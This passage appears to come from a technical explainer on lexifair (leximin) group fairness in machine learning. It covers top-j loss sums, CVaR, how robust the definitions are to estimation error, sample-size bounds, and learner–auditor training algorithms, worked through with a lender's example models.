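Minimising a single top-j sum does not generally produce a lexifair model, because different group losses can have the same sum. P and Q both have a top-2 sum of 0.60, but the two largest losses are 0.40 and 0.20 under P and 0.30 each under Q.

A lower sum can come with a higher largest loss. Suppose the lender finds another model, U, with losses of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40 for groups 1, 2 and 3. Its top-2 sum is 0.50, compared with 0.52 for R, so a lender who minimised only that sum would choose U. Group 3 would then have a loss of 0.40, although minimax fairness guarantees it a loss of at most 0.30. Minimising only T₃ has the same problem, because it selects P from the original four models. Minimising only T₁ is minimax fairness, which cannot distinguish between Q and R.

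The order of the rounds prevents the lender from lowering T₂ by making the worst-off group worse off, because the first round has already capped T₁ at 0.30.

### Counting the constraints

A cap on the top-j sum is equivalent to a separate cap on the total loss of every set of j groups. With three groups, a cap on the top-2 sum becomes three constraints:

- L₁(h) + L₂(h) ≤ c
- L₁(h) + L₃(h) ≤ c
- L₂(h) + L₃(h) ≤ c

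Each constraint is simple, but their number grows quickly. By round j, Diana and colleagues have one constraint for every set of between 1 and j groups:

number of constraints = C(K, 1) + C(K, 2) + … + C(K, j)

where C(K, r) is the number of ways to choose r groups from K. Three groups require seven constraints by the last round, and 20 groups require 1,048,575.

A developer can still check a given model easily by sorting the group losses and calculating running totals, because no set of r groups can have a larger total loss than the r worst-off. Henzinger and colleagues use the same shortcut to select panels that represent several groups. Their method solves a series of linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear objectives and constraints. These programs have exponentially many constraints, too many for a general-purpose solver, but the method needs only a routine that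 checks the total benefit of the m worst-off groups. The training procedure for lexifair models also relies on such a check.

### A compact form

Another approach removes the need to list sets of groups at all:

Tⱼ(h) = the minimum over t of [ j × t + the sum over all groups k of max(Lₖ(h) − t, 0) ]

Each group contributes only the part of its loss above the threshold t. For R and j = 2, a threshold of 0.20 gives 0.40 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.53. A threshold of 0.25 gives 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55. A threshold of 0.22, R's second-largest loss, gives 0.44 + 0.08 = 0.52, which is the top-2 sum.

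The formula works for any group losses:

1. Each of the j worst-off groups has a loss of t + (Lₖ − t), which is at most t + max(Lₖ − t, 0). Adding these up shows that Tⱼ is at most j × t plus the excesses of those j groups. Including the excesses of the other groups cannot lower the result, so the expression in brackets is never less than Tⱼ.
2. Now set t to the jth-largest loss. The j worst-off groups all have losses of at least t, so their excesses are exactly Lₖ − t. The other groups have losses of at most t and contribute nothing. The expression then equals Tⱼ.

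To cap the top-j sum at c, the developer adds the variable t and one variable dₖ for each group, with these constraints:

- dₖ ≥ Lₖ(h) − t and dₖ ≥ 0 for every group k
- j × t + d₁ + … + d_K ≤ c

If some values of the new variables satisfy these constraints, the top-j sum is at most c. For randomised models, the constraints are linear in the probabilities. Ogryczak and colleagues calculate that handling all K sums this way adds K² + K variables and K² constraints, not counting the constraints that keep each dₖ non-negative. With 20 groups, that is 420 variables and 400 constraints.

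The compact form comes from research on where to locate facilities. Ogryczak and Tamir (2003), in *Minimizing the sum of the k largest functions in linear time*, looked for the location that minimises the sum of the k longest distances to clients. This sum is the longest distance when k = 1 and the total distance when k equals the number of clients. Lexifairness replaces clients with groups and distances with losses.

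Ogryczak and colleagues later derived the formula in a different way. The top-j sum is the largest value of u₁L₁ + … + u_K L_K when each weight uₖ is between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to j, because the best choice gives a weight of 1 to each of the j worst-off groups. If the losses are known, this is a linear program. During training, the losses change with the model, so the weights and losses are both unknown and their products are no longer linear. The linear program's *dual*, a second program with the same optimal value, is the compact form, which doesn't multiply the losses by any unknown.

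The top-j sum still has kinks where two groups swap places in the sorted list. *On max-k-sums* describes how to construct smooth approximations for methods that need a smooth objective.

### Fixing groups instead of adding losses

If the class is convex, a developer can find lexifair models without sums. The developer finds the minimax value, then tests which groups cannot have a loss below it unless another group's loss rises above it. The developer fixes these groups' losses at that value and minimises the largest loss among the remaining groups. The test always finds at least one group. If each group's loss could fall below the minimax value in some model that kept the others at or below it, a mixture of those models would bring every group's loss below the minimax value, which contradicts the definition of that value.

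This can be faster because one round may settle many groups. Ogryczak and colleagues tested a version of the method on a 16-node network, where each of the 120 pairs of nodes needed a share of the capacity. It took 12 rounds, and the first settled 63 pairs. They expect such methods to be generally more efficient than the compact form on convex problems.

But the method can fail if the developer cannot randomise. Suppose there are only two models, with group losses of (0.30, 0.10) and (0.12, 0.30). The minimax value is 0.30, but each group's loss is below 0.30 under one of the models, so there is no group to settle. Adding up the largest losses still works, because both models have a top-1 sum of 0.30 and the first has the lower top-2 sum, 0.40 compared with 0.42. A developer who has only estimates of the losses would also find it hard to tell whether a group's loss can fall slightly or not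 at all.

### Conditional value at risk

Dividing a top-j sum by j gives the average loss of the j worst-off groups, which is a standard measure of risk in finance. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) of an investment at level α is its average loss in the worst 1 − α share of cases. At α = 0.95, for example, it is the average of the worst 5%. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, apply CVaR to group losses. If K groups have equal weight:

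CVaR at level 1 − j/K = Tⱼ(h) / j

Their paper gives the number of groups in the average as nα, where n is the total number of groups, but its limiting cases and minimisation formula require n(1 − α). For training, they use the compact form divided by j, a formula they credit to Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2000 work in finance.

A lexifair model therefore minimises CVaR at a series of levels, starting with the worst-off group alone and ending with the average over all groups. Williamson and Menon instead choose one level, which may cover only part of a group. With three groups and α = 0.5, the worst half consists of the worst-off group and half of the second worst-off. The lender's CVaR at this level is 0.333 for P, 0.300 for Q and 0.273 for R.

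The result depends on weighting the groups equally, as lexifairness does. If each group is weighted by its size, the worst half of the lender's population consists of groups 3 and 2, which make up 30% of the population, and a further 20% from group 1. CVaR is then 0.180 for P, 0.228 for Q and 0.232 for R, so the lender would choose P.

Averaging over groups instead of individuals also matters. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out that CVaR applied to individual losses doesn't distinguish between high losses spread over many cases and high losses concentrated in a few. With zero-one loss, any model that misclassifies at least 10% of people has an average loss of 1 over its worst tenth, no matter which groups the errors fall on.

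*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) describes CVaR another way, as a worst-case reweighting. With equally weighted groups, Tⱼ/j is the largest weighted average of the group losses when no group may have a weight above 1/j. All the weight can go on the worst-off group when j = 1, but it must be spread over at least two groups when j = 2.

Williamson and Menon also set out seven conditions for a *fairness risk measure*, a way of combining group losses into one number. CVaR meets all of them. One is convexity, which they defend partly by arguing that without it, a developer could lower the measured risk just by dividing people into finer groups. The measure must also exceed the average loss unless all groups have the same loss, and it must never fall when group losses rise, so levelling down cannot lower it.

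This last condition is easy to overlook because Williamson and Menon describe each measure as the average loss plus a penalty for unequal losses. With equally weighted groups, Q's average loss is 0.24 and its largest is 0.30, so the penalty at j = 1 is 0.06. Raising group 1's loss to 0.30 would eliminate the penalty but also raise the average by 0.06, so the j = 1 measure would stay at 0.30. Under lexifairness, the change would make Q worse because the top-3 sum would rise from 0.72 to 0.90.

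### Ordered weighted averages

A developer might prefer to combine all the positions in one objective. An *ordered weighted average* attaches a weight to each position in the sorted list, whichever group occupies it. Ogryczak and Tamir show that it can be rewritten using top-j sums:

w₁L₍₁₎ + … + w_K L₍K₎ = (w₁ − w₂)T₁ + (w₂ − w₃)T₂ + … + w_K T_K

If the weights are non-negative and never increase down the list, every sum has a non-negative coefficient, so the whole expression is convex. With three groups, the second-largest loss alone has weights of 0, 1 and 0. The coefficient of T₁ is then −1, which is why convexity fails.

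With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the lender's scores are 1.55 for R, 1.62 for Q, 1.65 for P and 1.92 for E. R is the best model, as it is under lexifairness, but P ranks above E, whereas lexifairness ranks E above P. Weights of 9, 3 and 1 emphasize the worst-off group more and reproduce the full lexifair order, with scores of 3.57 for R, 3.72 for Q, 4.16 for E and 4.25 for P.

These weights don't work for every set of models. Suppose one model has sorted losses of (0.301, 0, 0) and another has (0.300, 0.300, 0.300). Under lexifairness, the second model is better because its largest loss is 0.001 lower, but with weights of 9, 3 and 1, the weighted sum is lower for the first model (2.709) than for the second (3.9). Steeper weights would reverse this result, but they would fail in the same way if the gap between the largest losses were small enough. Ogryczak and colleagues note that no single aggregation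 function can express the ordering, although ordered weighted averages approach it as the differences between the weights grow without limit. If losses can take only finitely many values, rescaling them can turn the problem into an ordinary sum, but they warn that the large coefficients may cause serious computational problems.

Simpler combinations of group losses can fail to prioritize the second worst-off group. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) suggests combining the average with CVaR, which it calls average value at risk. Suppose the lender gives equal weight to the average of the three group losses and to the largest loss. Q scores 0.270 and R scores 0.272, so Q is preferred, because this objective gives the second and third largest losses the same weight.

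Breaking minimax ties by the average group loss, which also selects Q, is equivalent to minimising T₁ and then T_K. Ogryczak and colleagues call this a very rough approximation to the full ordering and suggest also minimising some of the sums in between. With 20 groups, a developer could minimise T₁, T₂, T₅ and T₂₀ in turn, which takes four rounds instead of 20.

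## What happens when the losses are slightly wrong?

Group losses in a sample only approximate those in the population, and training usually stops a little short of the best model. These errors matter little under minimax fairness. If every estimated group loss is within 0.01 of the true one, the model with the smallest estimated maximum loss has a true maximum loss within 0.02 of the minimax value. Lexifairness is more sensitive to such errors because each round depends on the results of earlier ones, so an error of 0.01 in the first round can change a later loss by 0.25.

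### An error in the first round

Diana and colleagues show this with two models and three groups. For an error of 0.01, the losses in their example are:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| W | 0.52 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Even mixture of V and W | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

V is the only minimax model, because using W at all raises group 1's loss above 0.50. Only V remains after the first round, so the lexifair losses are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.

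Suppose the developer overestimates the minimax value by 0.01 and keeps every model whose largest loss is at most 0.51. This allows mixtures that use W up to half the time. If the developer uses W with probability w, group 2 has a loss of 0.5 × (1 − w) and group 3 has a loss of 0.5 × w. The second-largest loss is lowest at w = 1/2, where both groups have a loss of 0.25. Only the even mixture remains after the second round, so the smallest loss is 0.25 instead of 0.

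Loosening the cap on the largest loss only adds models to choose from, so it cannot raise the lowest achievable second-largest loss. Here that loss falls from 0.50 to 0.25. But 0.25 then becomes a cap in the third round, and V doesn't meet it. The harm therefore starts with the third-largest loss, and Diana and colleagues note that it compounds when there are more groups.

Errors in the data have the same effect as errors in training. Suppose W's true loss on group 1 is 0.52, but its loss on the sample is lower. If the sample loss is 0.50, the lexifair model on the sample is the even mixture, but if it is 0.49, the lexifair model uses W about 98% of the time and has sample losses of about 0.49, 0.01 and 0.49. In a group of 500 people, the difference between 0.52 and 0.49 is 15 people.

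### Why closeness to the ideal losses fails as a definition

The obvious way to allow for errors is to accept any model whose sorted losses are all close to the lexifair ones:

L₍ⱼ₎(h) ≤ γⱼ + α for every j from 1 to ℓ

Diana and colleagues consider and reject this definition. With α = 0.01, the caps in the example are 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01. The even mixture exceeds the last cap by 0.24, although the only error was 0.01 in the first round. Only mixtures that use W at most 2% of the time meet the definition. The exact lexifair model always meets it, but a developer whose estimates are slightly off has no reliable way to find a model that does.

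The even mixture is also not clearly a bad choice. Compared with V, it raises group 1's loss by 0.01, lowers group 2's by 0.25 and raises group 3's by 0.25. If a largest loss of 0.51 is acceptable, the even mixture is the lexifair choice.

### Carrying slack through the rounds

The definition that Diana and colleagues adopt judges each round by what was still achievable after the errors in earlier rounds:

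1. Choose slacks ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_ℓ for the rounds, none of them larger than α. A round's slack may differ from model to model.
2. In round j, find the smallest jth-largest loss among the remaining models. Keep the models that exceed this value by no more than their slack.
3. A model h is *(ℓ, α)-lexifair* if, for some choice of slacks, it satisfies the following condition in every round:

L₍ⱼ₎(h) ≤ (smallest jth-largest loss among the models left after round j − 1) + εⱼ(h) + α

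A model may therefore miss the best remaining value by up to 2α in each round. The even mixture passes with a slack of 0.01 in the first round and zero afterwards. V passes with no slack, as does any model close to the ideal losses, so this definition relaxes the rejected one.

The words "for some choice of slacks" are essential. In *Leximin Approximation*, Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023) consider a rule that always grants the full slack in one round before calculating the best value for the next. In the example, the best second-largest loss would then be 0.25, so V, whose second-largest loss is 0.50, would fail even though it is exactly lexifair. Hartman and colleagues reject the rule because an approximate standard should always accept the exact solution.

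*Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) instead accepts solutions that are close to the ideal at every position, as well as any solution that ranks above one of these. The paper considers benefits and measures closeness in percentages, but the same idea works for losses with a fixed slack. The even mixture is then acceptable because its losses of (0.51, 0.25, 0.25) rank above (0.51, 0.51, 0.01). However, this rule gives better-off groups little protection. A model with a loss of 0.509 on all three groups would also pass, because its largest loss is below 0.51 and the first difference decides the ranking.

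### Approximate trade-offs

Henzinger and colleagues wanted an approximate standard that is as easy to interpret as the trade-off statement for exact lexifairness. In terms of losses, a model h satisfies their *ε-tradeoff* definition if the following holds for every alternative h′ and every position i:

If L₍ᵢ₎(h′) < L₍ᵢ₎(h) − ε, then L₍ⱼ₎(h′) > L₍ⱼ₎(h) for some earlier position j < i.

An alternative can therefore improve a position by more than ε only if it worsens one that is worse off. With ε = 0.01, both V and the even mixture qualify. A model with losses of (0.50, 0.50, 0.30) would not, because V lowers the smallest loss by 0.30 without raising the other two.

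Their *ε-recursive* definition instead works round by round. For each round, the developer chooses one slack between 0 and ε for all models and keeps the models within that slack of the best remaining value. A model is ε-recursive if it survives every round for some choice of slacks. This is stricter than the definition of Diana and colleagues, which lets the slack depend on the model.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that the ε-tradeoff and ε-recursive definitions accept exactly the same models:

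1. Suppose h is ε-tradeoff. In each round, set the slack to the gap between h's loss and the best remaining loss, so that h always survives. If a gap exceeded ε for the first time in round i, some remaining model h′ would have a loss more than ε below h's at position i. But h′ survived the earlier rounds, where the caps were equal to h's own losses, so it is no worse than h at any earlier position. This contradicts the ε-tradeoff condition, so every gap is at most ε.
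2. Suppose h is ε-recursive and h′ improves position i by more than ε. If h′ had still been available in round i, then h would have been too far from the best value to survive. An earlier round j must therefore have eliminated h′. Since h met the cap in that round and h′ did not, h′ has a larger loss at position j.

In the example with V and W, the models that qualify with ε = 0.01 are those that use W at most half the time. Their second-largest loss can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.50, and their smallest from 0 to 0.25. So even a small ε can leave the losses of the better-off groups largely undetermined.

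The ε-tradeoff definition can also reject models that are close to the ideal. Abernethy and colleagues give an example with three vectors, which a developer might encounter in this form:

| Model | Sorted losses | Within 0.01 of the ideal losses? | ε-tradeoff with ε = 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.05 | Yes (exact) | Yes (exact) |
| B | 0.51, 0.51, 0.06 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.51, 0.30, 0.30 | No | Yes |

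Neither test is a stricter version of the other. B fails the ε-tradeoff test because C has the same largest loss and a much smaller second-largest loss. C fails the closeness test because its smallest loss is 0.30 instead of 0.05.

According to Henzinger and colleagues, the training algorithms of Diana and colleagues satisfy the ε-recursive definition. The algorithms estimate one value per round and use it as a cap for every model, so the slack doesn't vary between models.

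### Sums with slack

Those algorithms work with top-j sums, and to define approximate convex lexifairness, Diana and colleagues replace the single sorted losses in their own definition with these sums. The sorted and summed versions accept the same models when there is no slack, but they write that they do not know the precise relationship between the two when the slack is positive.

The proof that the versions agree relied on every remaining model having the same top-(j − 1) sum. With slack, the remaining models can have different sums, so the two methods can choose different models. Suppose the lender from the earlier sections accepts a largest loss of 0.31 instead of 0.30. The second-largest loss is smallest when the lender uses P 10% of the time and R otherwise, which gives losses of 0.194, 0.218 and 0.31 for groups 1, 2 and 3. The top-2 sum is smallest when the lender uses R alone, because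 the mixture lowers group 2's loss by 0.002 but raises group 3's by 0.01, which increases the sum from 0.52 to 0.528. Both models satisfy both definitions with α = 0.01, so this example doesn't settle how the definitions are related.

Hartman and colleagues later provided part of the answer. Suppose a developer minimises each top-j sum to within ε and the final model meets all the caps. They prove that the model is then ε-tradeoff for the sorted losses, with the same ε however many groups there are. For losses, the argument is short:

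1. Suppose an alternative h′ is no worse than the final model h at any position before k and is more than ε better at position k.
2. The top sums of h′ up to position k − 1 are then no larger than those of h, so h′ meets all the earlier caps and was available in round k.
3. The top-k sum of h′ is more than ε below that of h. But h meets the cap for round k, which is at most ε above the best available sum. The sum of h′ would therefore be lower than the best available, which is impossible.

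The guarantee is slightly weaker if the solver's error is a percentage. For benefits, a solver that always reaches at least 90% of the best value gives a solution factor of about 0.89 instead of 0.90.

Step 3 requires the final model to meet its caps. In Diana and colleagues' analysis, the final model may exceed each cap by up to α, so this proof does not directly cover their algorithms. Their own theorem guarantees approximate convex lexifairness, which allows this excess.

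The alternative method, which fixes groups one at a time, can fail completely when the solver is inexact. Hartman and colleagues describe two parties who share one unit, so the fair shares are 0.5 each. If the solver returns 0.49 instead, either party could still get 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49. The method then finds no party whose share it can fix and may never finish.

### When smaller errors help

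For V and W, a developer can reduce the instability by estimating the losses more precisely. If the first round overestimates the minimax value by 0.001 instead of 0.01, the developer can use W only 5% of the time, and the smallest loss rises to 0.025 instead of 0.25.

Diana and colleagues use different models for each error size. For an error of α, they set W's loss on group 1 to 0.5 + 2α, so W is closer to being minimax when the error is smaller. They thus show that for every error size, there is a model class in which an error of that size does great damage, but they do not show that any single class is vulnerable to arbitrarily small errors.

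Abernethy and colleagues study this stronger kind of failure. They call a set of vectors *lexicographically stable* if sufficiently small errors can do only limited damage. For losses, the definition is:

For every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that, if the developer solves each round to within ε, no sorted loss of the final model is more than δ above its lexifair value.

In an unstable set, shrinking the error does not shrink the possible damage to zero. Abernethy and colleagues construct such a set from two line segments. In a version for three groups, the segments run from losses of (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.25) and then to (0.75, 0.375, 0.25). The starting point is lexifair. If the first round allows a largest loss of 0.5 + e, for any e > 0 up to 0.25, the second-largest loss is lowest on the second segment, at 0.5 − e/2. The smallest loss is 0.25 everywhere on that segment, so even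 a tiny error raises it from 0 to 0.25.

Randomising fixes this example. By mixing the first and last points, the developer can reach losses of (0.5 + e, 0.5 − e/2, e), where the smallest is only e. Abernethy and colleagues prove that this kind of repair always works when the set is a *convex polytope* (all the mixtures of finitely many points), so every convex polytope is lexicographically stable.

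Convexity and compactness alone are not enough, because a set with a curved boundary can be unstable. Their example, restated for losses, has L₁ between 0.5 and 1, L₂ and L₃ between 0 and 0.5, and the condition:

(L₁ − 0.5) × L₃ ≥ (0.5 − L₂)²

If L₁ is exactly 0.5, the left side is zero, so L₂ must be 0.5 and L₃ can be 0. The lexifair losses are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0), as they are for V and W. If L₁ is slightly higher, L₂ can fall, but only if L₃ is well above zero. Because of the square, a tiny increase in L₁ allows a much larger decrease in L₂. For example, raising L₁ by 0.0001 allows L₂ to fall by 0.007 if L₃ is about 0.49.

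The table shows the smallest loss when the first round uses its whole error allowance and the developer solves the later rounds exactly:

| Error in the first round | Smallest loss with V and W | Smallest loss in the curved set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.434 |
| 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.478 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.493 |

With V and W, the smallest loss approaches its lexifair value of 0 as the error shrinks. In the curved set, it approaches 0.5.

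Abernethy and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the guarantee of Hartman and colleagues, which holds for any set, because the two papers measure closeness differently. The results in the curved set are ε-tradeoff, since lowering the smallest loss would require raising the second-largest, but they are far from the lexifair losses.

These results suggest that lexifairness should be stable for randomised classifiers on a fixed sample, although neither Diana and colleagues nor Abernethy and colleagues state this as a theorem. Yes-or-no models produce only finitely many loss vectors on a finite sample, so the mixtures of those vectors form a convex polytope. The same argument does not apply to regression models with squared loss, because their set of loss vectors can have a curved boundary.

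Stability guarantees that some error is small enough, but it gives no bound on how small that error must be or how quickly a training method will reach that accuracy. V and W form a stable set when the developer randomises, yet an error of 0.01 still moves the smallest loss by 0.25. If W's loss on group 1 were 0.5002 instead of 0.52, an error of 0.0001 would do the same. The guarantee also covers only errors made in training on one sample, whereas the developer cares about the population, and a different sample would produce a different polytope.

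### From the sample to the population

Diana and colleagues prove that an approximately lexifair model on a sample is also approximately lexifair on the population, with more slack. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model's loss on every group in the sample is within β of its loss in the population. If a model is (ℓ, α)-convex lexifair on the sample, then with at least that probability it is (ℓ, α′)-convex lexifair on the population, where:

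α′ = α + 2ℓβ

For example, if α = 0.02, β = 0.005 and ℓ = 3, the slack grows from 0.02 to 0.05. The proof chooses new slacks that absorb the sampling errors:

1. A top-j sum adds up j losses, each of which is off by at most β. For any model, the sums on the sample and the population therefore differ by at most jβ.
2. The smallest top-j sum among the remaining models also differs by at most jβ.
3. Add these two differences to each model's slack. With the new slacks, each round keeps exactly the same models on the population as it did on the sample.
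4. The additional slack in round j is at most 2jβ, so it never exceeds 2ℓβ.

The definition lets the slack vary between models because of step 3. Sampling errors differ from model to model, so a single slack for the whole round could not account for them all.

Henzinger and colleagues show that their stricter definition lacks this robustness. Suppose three models have losses of (0.90, 0.80), (0.8999, 0.20) and (0.89, 0.80) for two groups. With ε = 0.01, the first model is not ε-tradeoff, because the second has a slightly lower larger loss and a smaller loss that is lower by 0.60. But if the second model's larger loss is 0.9001 on the sample, that model appears to make the worst-off group worse off, and the first model counts as ε-tradeoff. A measurement error of 0.0002 changes the result even though the tolerance is 50 times larger.

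A natural remedy is to ignore tiny harms to the worse-off group. An alternative would then rule out a model if it lowered one of the sorted losses by more than 0.02 without raising an earlier one by more than some minimum amount. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a suitable version of this rule would be robust to noise, but that there may be no model that satisfies it. Suppose the minimum harm is also 0.02 and the available sorted losses are (1.00, 0.38), (0.99, 0.42), (0.98, 0.46) and (0.97, 0.50). Each of the last three models fails because the model before it lowers the second loss by 0.04 and raises the first by only 0.01. The first model fails because the last one lowers the largest loss by 0.03.

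### How much data the smallest group needs

For yes-or-no predictions, Diana and colleagues turn the theorem into a sample size. To ensure that the slack no more than doubles, from α to 2α, it is enough for the smallest group in the sample to have a size of order:

ℓ² × (d × log n + log(K/δ)) / α²

Here n is the size of the whole sample, K is the number of groups, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and d is the *VC dimension* of the model class, which is the largest number of people for whom the class can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. A more flexible class has a larger d and needs more data. The formula omits a constant factor, so it shows how the required sample size grows but not the exact number of people needed.

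The factor ℓ²/α² follows from the theorem. The slack at most doubles if 2ℓβ ≤ α, that is, if every group loss is accurate to within α/(2ℓ). Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so halving the error takes four times as many people. Requiring five levels instead of one makes the permitted error five times smaller, which takes 25 times the data. Halving the slack takes four times the data, and doing both takes 100 times.

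A simpler calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the error rate of one fixed model on one group, where the true rate is 0.30, with 95% confidence:

| Levels, ℓ | Slack, α | Accuracy needed, α/(2ℓ) | People needed in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | about 1,300 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | about 5,200 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | about 32,000 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | about 129,000 |

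The theorem requires this accuracy for every model in the class and every group at once, which generally takes more data. By comparison, the 38% error rate for the 48 women under 30 in the sleep apnea study has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A model trained on less data than the formula calls for may still be approximately lexifair, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Adding groups has little direct effect on the formula's result, because K appears only inside a logarithm. Going from 10 groups to 20 adds only 0.7 to the term in brackets if the logarithm is natural. The larger effect is on data collection, because dividing people more finely makes the smallest group smaller. If the developer needs 32,000 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population, a random sample must include about 1.6 million people.

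The factor ℓ² applies only to the summed version. For the version with single sorted losses, Diana and colleagues prove that the slack grows from α to α + 2β whatever the number of levels, so five levels need no more data than one. If every group loss changes by at most β, each sorted loss also changes by at most β, even if the order of the groups changes.

Part of this difference arises because the slack applies to a sum of losses. A slack of 0.05 on the sum of five losses averages 0.01 per group, which is stricter than 0.05 on each loss. A developer who allowed a slack of 0.25 on the sums would need no more data for five levels than for one level with a slack of 0.05. But the definition uses the same limit on slack in every round, so the largest group loss could then also be further from the minimax value.

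## How is a lexifair model trained?

Ordinary training software can minimise a weighted average of people's losses. The main algorithms for minimax fairness and lexifairness repeat this training and change the weights according to which groups are doing badly.

### Training for the worst-off group

MinimaxFair, the algorithm that Diana and colleagues developed for minimax fairness, needs only one weight for each group. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana and colleagues describe it as a game between two parts of the program, a regulator that sets the weights and a learner that chooses a model:

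1. Set each group's weight λₖ to its share of the population.
2. Find the model with the smallest weighted loss, λ₁L₁(h) + … + λ_K L_K(h).
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss under that model). The number η is the *learning rate*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for N rounds. The final model is randomised and uses each of the N models with equal probability.

Step 2 assumes a *learning oracle*, a routine that solves the weighted training problem with no fairness requirement. The program gives each member of group k a weight of λₖ/nₖ, and someone in several groups gets the sum of the weights for those groups.

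Suppose the lender runs MinimaxFair with a learning rate of 1. The group weights start at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the learner chooses P. Group 3 has the highest loss under P, so its weight grows fastest. After seven rounds it has 48% of the total weight and Q has the lowest weighted loss, so the learner chooses Q for two rounds. This raises group 2's weight relative to group 1's, and the learner chooses R from then on. After 55 rounds, the randomised model has group losses of 0.186, 0.220 and 0.313. The largest is 0.013 above the minimax value because the randomised model still includes P from the early rounds.

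If losses lie between 0 and 1, the largest loss is within ε of the minimax value after this many rounds:

N = ln K / (2ε²)

With three groups and ε = 0.1, that is about 55 rounds, each with one call to the learning oracle. Twenty groups need about 150 rounds, and an ε of 0.01 with three groups needs about 5,500. The proof uses a learning rate below 1 and relies on the regulator's *regret*, which is how much better it would have done, on average, with the best fixed choice of weights in hindsight. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1 in every round:

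1. The best fixed choice puts all the weight on the final model's worst-off group. If the regret is at most ε, that group's loss is at most ε above the average weighted loss over the rounds.
2. The learner finds the best model for the weights in each round. Its weighted loss is therefore no higher than that of a minimax model, which is at most the minimax value.
3. The largest loss of the final model is therefore at most ε above the minimax value.

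A variant seeks the lowest average loss that keeps every group's loss under a ceiling. It gives each group an extra weight, which it raises while the group's loss is above the ceiling and lowers, though never below zero, while the loss is below the ceiling. The guarantee then requires (1/ε² + 2K)² / (4ε²) rounds, or 280,900 for three groups and ε = 0.1.

Neither algorithm uses negative weights, which would make squared loss non-convex. Diana and colleagues point out that similar algorithms for equalizing group losses generally need negative weights, and so often cannot use ordinary linear regression as their oracle.

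### The game between learner and auditor

Diana and colleagues train a lexifair model one level at a time, from level 1 to level ℓ, with a separate game at each level. At level j, the program uses its estimates of the smallest achievable top sums for the earlier levels as caps c₁ to cⱼ₋₁. It then looks for the smallest cap cⱼ on the top-j sum that a model can meet while also meeting the earlier caps.

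In each round, a learner proposes a model and a value for cⱼ. An auditor then puts penalty weights on sets of groups whose total loss exceeds the cap for their size. The learner tries to minimise the following payoff, and the auditor tries to maximise it:

payoff = cⱼ + the sum over all sets of up to j groups of [penalty weight × (total loss of the set − cap for sets of that size)]

The penalty weights are nonnegative and sum to at most B = (α + jM)/α, where α is the slack and M is the largest possible loss on one person. The payoff is linear in the weights, so the auditor does best by putting all of B on the set that exceeds its cap by the most. If no set exceeds its cap, all the weights are zero.

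The auditor can find that set by sorting the group losses from highest to lowest and comparing the first j running totals with their caps, because the r worst-off groups have the largest total loss of any r groups. With 20 groups, the last level needs 20 comparisons instead of more than a million.

In MinimaxFair, the regulator adjusts its weights gradually and the learner finds the best response. Lexifair training reverses these roles, so the learner adjusts gradually and the auditor plays the best response. This is because the auditor can find its best response with only a sort, whereas adjusting gradually would require it to keep track of a weight for every set of groups.

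### One round by hand

Suppose the lender has reached level 2 with a first cap of 0.30, a slack of 0.1 and a largest possible loss of 1. The learner proposes model Q and a second cap of 0.55.

1. Q's sorted losses are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.12, and groups 2 and 3 are the two worst-off.
2. The running totals are 0.30 for one group and 0.60 for two.
3. The first total meets its cap of 0.30. The second exceeds its cap of 0.55 by 0.05.
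4. The total penalty weight is B = (0.1 + 2)/0.1 = 21. The auditor puts all of it on the set of groups 2 and 3, so the payoff is 0.55 + 21 × 0.05 = 1.60.

For these weights, the payoff is 21 × (L₂ + L₃) − 20 × c₂. The learner can reduce it by lowering the losses of groups 2 and 3 or by raising the second cap. Of the lender's four models, R has the lowest total for the two groups, 0.52. If the learner reached R, both running totals would be within their caps and the penalties would drop to zero. The payoff would then equal c₂, and the learner could lower this cap towards 0.52.

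If the learner had proposed P instead, the running totals would have been 0.40 and 0.60, which exceed their caps by 0.10 and 0.05. The auditor would then have put the weight of 21 on group 3 alone. The worst-off group therefore stays protected during the search for a lower top-2 sum.

The learner takes many small steps, and the program averages its proposals over all the rounds. Freund and Schapire proved in 1996 that if both players have low regret, their average choices are close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing its choice alone. Let ν be the most that either player could gain, and let OPT be the smallest cⱼ that any model can meet together with the earlier caps. Diana and colleagues show that the average model is then nearly optimal:

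1. The auditor could put all of B on the worst violation, so the payoff is at least cⱼ + B × (largest excess over a cap) − ν.
2. The learner could propose a model that achieves OPT. This model meets every cap, so the penalties could not raise its payoff above OPT. The actual payoff is therefore at most OPT + ν.
3. Together, these give cⱼ + B × (largest excess) ≤ OPT + 2ν. It follows that cⱼ is at most OPT + 2ν. Since OPT exceeds cⱼ by at most jM, the largest excess is at most (jM + 2ν)/B.

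The algorithm plays enough rounds to make ν = α/2. With the chosen value of B, the estimated cap is then at most α above OPT, and the model exceeds each cap by at most α. In the lender's case, the largest possible excess is (2 + 0.1)/21 = 0.1.

### Regression and classification

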